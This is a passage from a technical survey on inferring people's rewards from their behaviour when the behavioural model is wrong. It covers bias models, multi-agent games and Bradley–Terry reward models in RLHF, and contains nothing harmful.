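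Strong log-concavity rules out the bottom row. If changing θ in some direction only shaped the reward, every action would keep the same probability, so the log probability would be flat in that direction and c would be zero. Hong and colleagues also assume separately that the best-fitting θ is unique. They deliberately set aside the problem of identifying the reward to study mistakes in the model alone. Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward fits in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues never establish when log-concavity should hold. Both objections are fair, but they limit where the optimistic result applies rather than refute it.

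The middle row works because the anchor is true. It would not be enough for the observer to pick the same reward by convention. Skalse and Abate show that when the true reward could be anything, a rule for choosing among the fitting rewards can at best halve the worst error that the ambiguity causes. Knowing that the true reward has some special form can improve this guarantee only if the inferred reward must have that form too. If the true reward probably has the form, and the observer looks for rewards that have it, the inferred reward will probably be close.

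With a true anchor, the error in the estimated reward shrinks as the error in the model of behaviour shrinks, but it can still be large. In the illness data that van der Laan and colleagues reanalysed, raising the discount factor made the estimated reward for staying at home almost five times as large, even with the same anchor.

The two groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between parameters, while Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance. The two nearly indifferent shoppers are almost identical by the squared distance but as different as two people can be by the STARC distance. If two rewards differ only by a large amount of shaping, the squared distance between them is large and the STARC distance is zero. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance for this reason, but it is a sensible measure when the parameter is the position of a landing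 pad. Hong and colleagues avoided measuring the loss from acting on the inferred reward because the planner might use that reward in an environment that magnifies small errors.

Hong and colleagues also average over the person's choices and the states the person visits, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward. Hong and colleagues mention a similar split in Bayesian statistics, where one study found that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and another found that conclusions are stable when similarity is measured differently.

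An observer can make the inferred reward stable by penalising some rewards more than others, but a stable reward may still be wrong. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy divided by μ, where μ measures how sharply the penalty curves. But the error here is the distance from the reward inferred when the learner matches the expert exactly. The slope of the penalty is zero at that reward, so if the penalty is the squared size of the reward, the inferred reward is zero whatever the expert wants.

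Villin and colleagues give a more useful guarantee, which applies when some reward close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour under the assumed model. A planner who uses the learned reward then does about as well in new environments as the person would, apart from the usual estimation error. This covers a wrong temperature as a special case. Skalse and Abate give a similar general condition for softmax models. A mistake in the model is tolerable exactly when, for any given reward, people with that reward behave as the model would predict for some reward that ranks policies in nearly the same way.

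An observer can check only some of these conditions. The curvature c depends only on the assumed model, so the observer can calculate it and see which parts of the reward have little effect on behaviour. The divergence in Hong and colleagues' bound is harder to measure, because it compares the person's behaviour with the model's prediction for their true reward, which the observer doesn't know. A good fit at the inferred reward doesn't show that the divergence is small, since a wrong model can fit perfectly. To measure the divergence, the observer needs to watch people in situations where their reward is known, as it was for the players who had to reach the landing pad.

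## Can people's mistakes be learned from their behaviour?

People's mistakes tend to follow patterns. For example, people put off dull tasks, underestimate how long work will take and overlook good options. An observer who knew these patterns could build them into the behavioural model and still work out what people want. But the observer can't learn the patterns from behaviour alone, because any habit could be either a mistake or a preference. With some outside knowledge, such as what people wanted in a few cases, the observer can learn a good deal.

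### What ignoring mistakes costs

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight kinds of irrational people, including short-sighted ones, optimists and people who overestimate their control over events. In 20 small random environments, an observer used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible rewards the person was pursuing. When the observer knew how the person was irrational, it often inferred the reward better than it would have from a perfectly rational person. Wrongly assuming softmax choice did far more harm than the irrationality itself, and was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour.

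One of their examples is a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A person who plans only four steps ahead doesn't see the larger reward and walks to the smaller one. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, and the observer thinks each could be any whole number from 0 to 4, which makes 25 combinations. An observer with the right model of the person learns only that the near reward is worth more than 0, which leaves 20 combinations. An observer who assumes softmax choice with a temperature of 0.1 thinks a person with the true rewards would have about one chance in ten trillion of choosing the near one (ignoring discounting). After a single walk, this observer has practically ruled out the true rewards, while one who ignored the walk would still give them one chance in 25.

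The same grid shows why irrational behaviour can be informative. A rational person walks to the far reward whether the near one is worth 0 or 1, but a short-sighted person goes to the near one only if it is worth 1. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Watching drivers who planned only three steps ahead removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

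The observer doesn't always need to know the exact bias. In many of the tests, assuming the right kind of irrationality with the wrong strength was much better than assuming softmax choice. However, the tests used only simulated people. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out that with real people, researchers have no independent way of knowing the true reward.

### Misjudging the options

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. An observer who assumes the shopper considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

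This kind of error can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose someone who dislikes lava knows of only two routes, which cross 3 and 4 squares of it, and takes the one that crosses 3. The observer initially thinks it equally likely that the person values all lava squares at −1 each or at +1 each, and assumes softmax choice with a temperature of 1. If the observer knows which two routes the person was choosing between, the probability that the person dislikes lava rises to 73%. If the observer believes the options were routes crossing 0, 1 and 3 squares, it falls to 4%, because the person seems to have chosen the route with the most lava.

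Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in grids with lava, using randomly drawn lists of routes for the person and the observer. They measured regret relative to what the observer would have achieved with the correct list. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, but regret was sometimes large. When the observer's list included a route better than any the person had but left out some of the person's routes, the mean regret was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the list included such a route without leaving out any of the person's, the mean was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6.

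Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. A list that includes the person's real alternatives usually contains something worse than what they chose, which makes a complete reversal less likely. This approach doesn't solve the peanut problem, though, because the observer's mistake there was to assume too many options.

### Any reward fits some way of choosing

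In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could infer the reward and the behavioural model together. They call the behavioural model a planner because it turns a reward into a policy.

Even if the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, in every situation, every possible reward fits it, because the person's planner might ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Watching the person in new environments can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't remove this one.

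Suppose the shopper always shops when the fridge is empty and stays in when it is full. The next table lists five explanations of this routine. For each, it gives the regret, starting from an empty fridge, if someone plans for the shopper using that explanation's reward.

| How the shopper chooses | Reward | Best plan for that reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead and picks the best action | The true reward | Alternate between shopping and dinner | 0 |
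| Ignores the reward and follows the routine | 0 for everything | Any plan | up to 14.21 |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the routine, otherwise 0 | Follow the routine | 0 |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the routine, otherwise 0 | Never follow the routine | 4.21 |
| Plans ahead and picks the worst action | The opposite of the true reward | Shop every evening | 14.21 |

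In the last row, the shopper is perfectly anti-rational. They enjoy shopping and hate proper dinners, but always choose the plan that is worst for them. Someone who believed this and tried to help would send them shopping every evening, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Believing the third row does no harm here only because the shopper makes no mistakes. If they did, someone using that explanation would treat every mistake as something the shopper wanted.

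Choosing a cautious plan doesn't avoid the problem. Any plan's regret under a given reward and its regret under the opposite reward add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies. So at least one of the two regrets is at least half that difference, which is 7.1 for the shopper.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Most of these explanations seem contrived, so we might hope to rule them out by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that writes them both out. Their argument has five steps:

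1. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short instruction. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any planner and reward that produce it.
2. Given the policy, a few short instructions are enough to construct the explanations in the middle three rows of the table.
3. Those explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one that fits, whatever that is.
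4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. The sensible explanation and the anti-rational one are therefore about equally complex.
5. The sensible explanation is probably much more complex than the simplest one, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes.

The first four steps hold in any programming language in which the instructions are short. The fifth is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human mistakes would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and product. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for separating mistakes from preferences.

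This evidence shows that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might well contain something like desires and imperfect ways of pursuing them. The sensible explanation would then be slightly simpler than the contrived ones. Physicists could likewise explain any set of observations with a law that lists them, but they still find simplicity a useful guide. This objection weakens the fifth step but not the fourth, since a program needs no more code to minimise a reward than to maximise it.

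Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the program can just run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one contrived explanation can cover some states and another can cover the rest.

Observing a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Calling makes sense under both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Someone who could follow her reasoning could tell which reward was hers, but only if they knew which of her thoughts were about the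 cards and which were about Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which concern what people want or what counts as a mistake and don't come from behaviour. They note that people constantly judge each other's desires and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions.

### Which assumptions help?

Assuming that people are roughly competent rules out the anti-rational shopper. But this assumption alone favours the explanation that the shopper likes following the routine, because a shopper with that preference never makes a mistake. The observer must also restrict the possible reward functions, for example by assuming that reward depends on where people end up and not on what they do to get there.

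An observer can learn more about people's mistakes by knowing what they want in some situations. If the observer knows that someone wants money and sees them regularly pick the better-paid job, that person isn't trying to do badly. If their choices change when their aims change, they aren't ignoring their aims. But the observer must assume that people choose in the same way when their aims are unknown, and someone who chooses jobs sensibly might still choose pensions badly.

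The observer can also specify the likely mistakes in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, $100 today is better than $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, is better than $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Someone who discounts like this will make plans and later abandon them.

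Suppose a doughnut gives 10 units of pleasure at once and 5 of regret a step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café gives 2 units of pleasure at once and 10 a step later. The café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop. With k = 1, someone ten steps from the doughnut shop values the doughnut at 0.49 and the café at 0.87, so they set off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, they value the doughnut at 7.5 and the café at 3.17, so they go in. Someone who foresees this may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

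Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to find which of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise best explained an agent's walks. In one test, the agent went to a doughnut shop twice and took a long detour to the vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because temptation explained both the detour and the doughnuts. A version that left out hyperbolic discounting, and so couldn't account for temptation, inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

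When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 27 of them (54%) thought that the agent preferred the café. With so few people, that result can't be distinguished from an even split. The paper gives a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error, so the margin should be about 14 points. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model shares their assumptions, which may be wrong.

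Allowing for a bias can at least prevent overconfidence. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans consider someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. An observer who assumes softmax choice becomes very confident by the sixth day that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person finishes it, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to their original beliefs. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

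Researchers have written similar models for other biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on the idea that people have limited attention and so plan with a simplified picture of the world. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model attitudes to risk. Someone offered a choice between €50 and an even chance of €200 or nothing might take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but gamble if they already have €100. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the reward is known and infer the attitude to risk. Even then, a range of attitudes usually fits the same behaviour.

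How much an observer can learn also depends on which decisions they watch. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. A doctor who starts treating patients once the probability of disease reaches 20% seems to regard a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that such trade-offs are easier to infer when the decisions are more uncertain, and that the observer can sometimes identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that any such result still requires an assumption that limits how people can go wrong.

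### Learning the mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model without specifying any biases in advance. They simulated 12 kinds of agent in random 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Six of the agents chose without noise: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, two hyperbolic discounters, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these.

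The behavioural model was a neural network designed to imitate planning. It took a grid and a reward as input and produced a policy. In one method, the researchers trained it on 7,000 grids for which they knew both the agent's reward and its policy. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward for 1,000 other grids until the network produced the agent's policy.

The other method did not require knowing any of the agents' rewards. The researchers first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, which built in the assumption that people are roughly competent. They then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the real agents' behaviour. For comparison, they trained networks to imitate optimal or softmax agents and left them unadjusted.

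The table shows how much of the largest possible true reward a planner would obtain by using the inferred reward.

| Behavioural model | Average of 12 agents | Optimal agent | Overconfident agent with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67% | 87% | 7% |
| Assumed softmax | 80% | 74% | 84% |
| Learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 79% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86% | 89% | 86% |
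| Learned, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the behavioural model worked better on average than assuming one, provided the researchers used known rewards or started with a model of competent behaviour. Without either, the method failed completely, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Shah and colleagues still considered the results mixed, because the network was only an approximate planner. For the optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results support this only for agents without noise. For those six agents, the exact algorithm recovered an average of 96% and the network 87%. Five of the six were biased, but they often reached the best square anyway,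 which was enough to identify it. For the noisy agents, the exact algorithm recovered 48% and the network 92%.

The method that failed to recover the rewards was the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in each grid, kept the rewards the same and tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves. For the optimal agent, the method that did not start by assuming competence predicted 72% of moves correctly, and the one trained on known rewards predicted 62%. The exact algorithm recovered almost all of the reward but predicted only 26% of moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. If training does not fix what a network's reward input means, the network can predict behaviour well from rewards that are useless outside that network.

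### Going straight from behaviour to reward

With enough known rewards, the observer can skip the behavioural model. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on tasks for which they have both examples of behaviour and the true rewards of some states. For a new task, the network predicts the reward of any state from the behaviour. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average reward of people who behave that way. Planning with that average gives the best expected result possible when the behaviour is the only evidence about the new task's rewards.

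They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks. In some tests, the demonstrator reached for a point on the opposite side from the goal, much like the anti-rational shopper. The method could learn to reverse this error because its training data paired similar behaviour with the true goals. In another test, the demonstrator was supposed to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Robots that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. The method also recovered nearly all of the reward from every agent in Shah and colleagues' grid test.

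It can need a lot of data, however. In a harder version of the pick-and-place task, where the demonstrator circled the wrong place, the robot covered 78% of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, it covered 2%. When the labelled states left out places the robot might go, the network sometimes incorrectly gave those places high rewards, and the robot headed for them.

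Schwarzer and colleagues took the true rewards from a simulator. With people, someone has to decide what they really wanted in the training examples, so the normative assumptions are needed again. Researchers can tell volunteers what to aim for, but volunteers may also want to finish quickly or impress the experimenter. People may make different mistakes when pursuing their own goals, and the guarantee requires the same kind of behaviour in training and in use.

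People's mistakes also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. It considers a person whose average shortfall from the best they could have done shrinks towards zero, and one whose behaviour gradually approaches softmax choice. The paper proves that the observer can learn the person's preferences in some of these cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

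### Does predicting choices reveal preferences?

Large language models can now predict human choices in many kinds of task at once. The best-known example is Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes Centaur as remarkably good at predicting participants' behaviour, but raises theoretical concerns about its developers' view that it could be a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

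An observer who wants to infer preferences can use a model like Centaur as an estimated policy that covers a very wide range of situations. This could greatly reduce errors about what people do. But even a perfect predictor wouldn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their argument already assumes that the policy is known.

Choosing a reward by how well it predicts behaviour can also go wrong in a more ordinary way. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but two small errors about how the person pursues it predicts 98%, so a system that selects for accuracy alone will choose the wrong reward.

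A good predictor will reproduce people's mistakes. If people offer more for chocolate after writing down a high number, the predictor should learn to predict higher offers in that situation. An observer who assumes softmax choice will infer that the number makes people like chocolate more. The predictor can show how large the effect is, but the observer still has to decide whether it is a mistake.

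Data from psychology experiments could still help, if people make similar mistakes outside the laboratory. Researchers often pay participants for achieving a stated goal, so these experiments could provide the known rewards that the methods of Shah and Schwarzer need.

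## What changes when several agents act on one another?

A new shop in a small town does well if it is the only one and badly if a competitor opens across the street, so the owner's decision whether to open depends on what they expect the competitor to do. To infer the owner's preferences from that decision, an observer also needs to estimate the competitor's policy.

When several agents interact, each agent's reward r(s,a,b) depends on the state s, its own action a and the other agents' actions b. The transition probabilities can also depend on all three. If the other agents keep to fixed policies, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions are averaged over the others' actions. Single-agent methods work on this process, but they recover only the averaged rewards, which change when the other agents behave differently.

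### Two firms and a market

Suppose firms A and B decide at the same time whether to enter each of many similar towns. For A, staying out is worth 0, entering alone is worth 2, and entering together with B is worth −1. A chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1. If B enters half of the towns, entering is worth 0.5 to A on average, so A enters 62% of the towns.

An observer knows A's entry rate exactly. The observer also knows that competing is worth −1 to A, and wants to infer the reward for entering alone. The log odds of A's entry are 0.5, so

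(1 − q) × r(alone) + q × (−1) = 0.5,

where q is B's entry rate. The next table shows what the observer infers from a wrong estimate of q. In the last two rows B really enters 90% of towns, which lowers A's own entry rate to 33%.

| B's true entry rate | Estimated entry rate | Inferred reward for A of entering alone (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 60% | 2.75 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 |
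| 90% | 95% | 5 |

The error is largest when B nearly always enters. A then rarely has a town to itself, so the reward for that outcome must be very high to make much difference to A's average reward.

If the observer doesn't know what competing is worth, the equation has two unknowns. A reward of 0.5 for entering, with or without B, fits A's behaviour just as well and would mean that A doesn't care about B.

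### Watching the rival change

The observer can separate the two rewards by finding towns where B behaves differently. If B enters only 20% of towns in another region, A's log odds there rise to 1.4. The difference of 0.9 comes from a change of 0.3 in B's entry rate, so competition must lower A's reward by 3. This assumes that A's rewards are the same in both regions.

B's behaviour also has to differ enough between the regions. If B enters 50% of towns in one region and 20% in the other, the observer needs about 1,300 towns in each region to estimate the cost of competition with a standard error of 0.3. If the rates are 50% and 51%, the observer needs about 940,000 towns in each.

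*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) studies this problem when decisions also affect the future. In the example, staying out is an anchor action because it is worth zero whatever B does. Without an anchor, when there are two states and the rival has two actions, the observer needs at least three different rival policies and two different sets of transition probabilities to determine the rewards up to a constant. More variation in the transitions cannot make up for too little variation in the rival's behaviour. If that behaviour varies a tenth as much, the observer needs roughly 100 times as much data, or 10,000 times as much if the reward depends on what two rivals do jointly.

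Liu and Lin checked how much they could learn from American Airlines' records about the effect of its competitor Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 observations, each covering one route in one quarter. Even for the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence, the interval was 52.7 units of log odds wide, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much data.

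Watching the same agents in different groups also provides variation. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses this to rule out rewards that explain an agent's behaviour in one group but not in another. It also allows agents to care about each other's rewards, which makes it more ambiguous which rewards explain their behaviour.

An observer may not need the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads an agent to respond to others approximately as it would under the true reward.

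### Estimating a game in two steps

With several firms, Rust's nested method would have to solve the whole game for each guess at the unknown parameters, such as the cost of entry. Solving even one realistic game can be very slow. *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (Bajari, Benkard and Levin, 2007) estimates the parameters without solving the game.

The first step is to estimate every firm's policy and the transition probabilities from the records. The firms are assumed to be in a Markov perfect equilibrium, where each firm's policy depends only on the current state and its own private circumstances, and no firm could gain by changing its policy alone. Firms therefore have correct expectations about each other, so the estimated policies also describe what each firm expects its rivals to do.

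Next, they simulate the market. Starting from some state, the computer draws each firm's private circumstances, looks up its action, records its profit and draws the next state. Averaging many runs gives the value of the firm's estimated policy. The computer then repeats the simulation with one firm following a different policy while its rivals keep to theirs.

Finally, they look for parameters under which none of these deviations pays. For firm i, estimated policies π̂ and an alternative policy π′, this requires

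Vᵢ(s; π̂ᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′, π̂₋ᵢ),

where π̂₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other firms. Estimation errors may make it impossible to satisfy every inequality, so the method minimises the sum of the squared violations. If profits are a weighted sum of known quantities, the computer needs to simulate each policy only once, because changing the weights just rescales the totals.

When firm B enters half of the towns, we can compare firm A's actual policy with always entering and never entering. A would do better by always entering if entry were worth more than 1.76 on average, and by never entering if it were worth less than −1.06. The reward for entering alone must therefore lie between −1.13 and 4.51. Considering smaller deviations narrows the range. For A to gain nothing by changing its entry rate to 55% or 70%, while still picking the towns that suit it best, the reward must lie between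 1.70 and 2.34.

The method also works for continuous decisions such as how much to invest, and it can give a range when the data don't determine a single answer. Bajari and colleagues found that it performed well in simulations even with fairly small data sets. But the data may not cover every state that matters. If the threat of a price war deters firms from undercutting one another, the war may never happen, and the data will then contain no direct evidence of what it would cost.

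Semenova designed her correction for policy errors with this method in mind. In a game, the correction has to cover every player's policy. In one of her examples, Apple decides whether to release a new phone while another company decides whether to sell a fake, so the observer has to estimate both companies' choice probabilities and correct for errors in those estimates.

### How errors about other agents spread

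Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general bound on the error in the reward. For two agents, let π be the policy of the agent whose reward we want and ν the policy of the other. Under softmax choice,

Σ ν(b|s) r(s,a,b) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ ν(b|s) p(s′|s,a,b) V(s′),

where the sum on the left is over b and the one on the right is over b and s′. This is the single-agent equation with everything averaged over the other agent's actions. If the estimates are π̂, ν̂ and p̂, their theorem bounds |r(s,a,b) − r̂(s,a,b)| by

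1 / (ν(b|s) ν̂(b|s)) × { τ |log π(a|s) − log π̂(a|s)| + γ max |Σ (p(s′|s,a,b) − p̂(s′|s,a,b)) V(s′)| + R × TV(ν, ν̂) }.

The maximum is over the other agent's actions, and R is the largest possible size of a reward. A version in the appendix is twice as large.

The first two terms in the braces resemble the single-agent results. The last contains the total variation distance TV, which in the proof is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of the other agent's actions (many textbooks halve this sum). This distance is zero only if the observer estimates the other agent's policy exactly in that state.

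When the observer estimates B's entry rate as 60% instead of 50%, TV is 0.2. A's policy is known and R is 2, so the bound is 2 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 2, and the actual error is 0.75. For an estimate of 95% instead of 90%, the bound is 40 and the actual error is 3. In this example, dividing by the estimated probability alone is enough, and it gives much tighter bounds of 1 and 4.

The theorem leaves out part of the error caused by a wrong estimate of ν, because the published proof drops the effect of the other agent's actions on the future. Suppose meeting B starts a price war that makes the next year worth 6 less to A. With γ = 0.9, overestimating B's entry rate by 10 percentage points then makes the inferred reward for entering alone 2.1 too high instead of 0.75. Including this effect could multiply the TV term by about 1/(1 − γ).

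The theorem also assumes a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent follows softmax choice and correctly anticipates the others' policies. The observer must also know the temperature. If A wrongly believes that B enters only 30% of towns, A will enter 75% of them. An observer who knows that B enters 50%, and assumes that A knows it too, will infer a reward of 3.2 for entering alone. Better estimates of either firm's policy won't remove this error, because it comes from a wrong assumption about what A believes.

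Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward in a zero-sum game is much easier to identify if it is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one player's action. This is a strong assumption. If A's reward had this form, B's entry would reduce it by the same amount whether or not A entered, so B's entry could not directly affect A's decision. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also studies zero-sum games but aims to recover every reward that produces the observed equilibrium.

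In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) treat a team that shares one reward as a single agent that chooses everyone's actions together, so their bound has no separate term for other agents' policies. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team. Three robots with five actions each have 125 joint actions. Tian and colleagues use symmetry to get more from each demonstration. If rotating the scene should rotate the robots' movements in the same way, every recorded demonstration also supplies rotated copies.

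### Several equilibria

The same rewards can support several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 3; if both hunt hare, each gets 1; otherwise both get nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Suppose an observer only ever sees two hunters hunt stag together. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that the observer can infer only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. The reward when both hunt hare could be anything. If the observer sets it to −1, hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium, so the observer will wrongly predict that the hunters could never settle on hunting hare.

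Noisy behaviour reveals more about the rewards, because each hunter sometimes faces a partner who chooses hare. In one example, the hunters had the same rewards but different temperatures, and hunted stag 78% and 89% of the time. From these rates and the known temperatures, Freihaut and Ramponi could work out that hunting stag is better by 3 when the partner hunts stag, and hunting hare by about 1 when the partner hunts hare.

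Softmax choice guarantees a single equilibrium only when the temperature is high enough, although they argue that it does so in general. At a temperature of 0.25, the hunters can settle into either hunting stag almost all the time or hunting hare 97% of the time.

Multiple equilibria can also mislead an observer who combines records from different places. Suppose both firms in the entry example have A's rewards and a temperature of 0.25. In half of the towns A almost always enters and B enters 2% of the time, while in the other half their roles are reversed. Overall, each firm enters 51% of the time. An observer who assumes a single equilibrium will infer that entering alone is worth 1.05 instead of 2. The observer could detect the mistake from how often both firms enter the same town, which is only 2% of the time, whereas independent choices at those rates would produce 26%.

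Bajari and colleagues assume that all their data come from one equilibrium. If so, the observer doesn't need to know what other equilibria exist to infer the rewards. Predicting the effect of a new tax is harder, because even the correct rewards may not determine which equilibrium firms will move to.

### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Inference is simpler when several people pursue the same reward without affecting one another, and their differences in skill can help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider an observer who watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as professional and amateur racing drivers. The observer knows a limit ξ on how much value each weaker expert loses compared with the optimal one.

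A weaker expert takes some of the actions that an optimal one avoids, and if the total loss is small, those actions can't be very bad. With ζ(s,a) again standing for how much worse action a is than the best one, the rewards must satisfy, for every starting state,

Σ d(s) π(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξ, summing over states and actions,

where π is the weaker expert's policy and d(s) is the expected discounted number of times they visit state s.

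Suppose the shopper always acts optimally and has a flatmate with the same tastes who never shops. Starting from an empty fridge, the flatmate's evenings of toast add up to 10 after discounting. If the observer knows that the flatmate loses at most 5 in discounted reward by never shopping, each evening of toast can be at most 0.5 worse than shopping. An observer who already knows the rewards for shopping and a proper dinner can then conclude that toast is worth between −0.08 and 0.42, whereas the shopper's behaviour alone would also be consistent with a value of −1,000.

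A flatmate who behaved exactly like the shopper would add no information, and neither would a very loose limit on the flatmate's loss. The observer also needs more data to estimate the weaker experts' policies, especially if they take some actions only rarely. The limit must also be correct. The flatmate loses 4.21, so an observer who believed the loss was at most 3 would conclude that toast is worth at least 0.12, when its true value is 0.

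## Do reward models trained on human comparisons have the same problem?

Reward models have the same two problems. Developers use a limited number of comparisons to estimate how people choose, and they assume a rule linking those choices to what people value. Each comparison is a single decision, which removes several of the ambiguities of sequential behaviour, but the assumed rule is still wrong in ways that more data can't correct.

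Most developers use reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. They first train a reward model to predict which of two responses to a prompt human annotators will pick, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Softmax choice between two responses

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is softmax choice between two options, with the temperature set to 1:

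P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x,A)) / (exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))).

The annotator's real probability of picking each response is the unknown policy. The behavioural model assumes that the log odds of picking A over B equal the reward gap r(x,A) − r(x,B).

If annotators prefer A to B 95% of the time, the reward gap between them is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the recorded rate is 99%, the inferred gap is 4.60, which is 56% too large. The same four-point error at an even split, 54% instead of 50%, would change the gap by only 0.16. Even with 20 annotators, a true rate of 95% leaves a 36% chance that they all pick A, which would make the estimated gap infinite. Developers rarely collect many comparisons of the same pair. They rely on the network to pool information from similar responses, which reduces the noise but can introduce bias.

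### What disappears in a single step

A comparison has no next state, so potential shaping reduces to adding the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) treats rewards that differ in this way as equivalent, because they predict the same choices and lead to the same trained language model. The developer doesn't need to know a discount factor or where actions lead. However, scores for different prompts are not comparable, so a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1.

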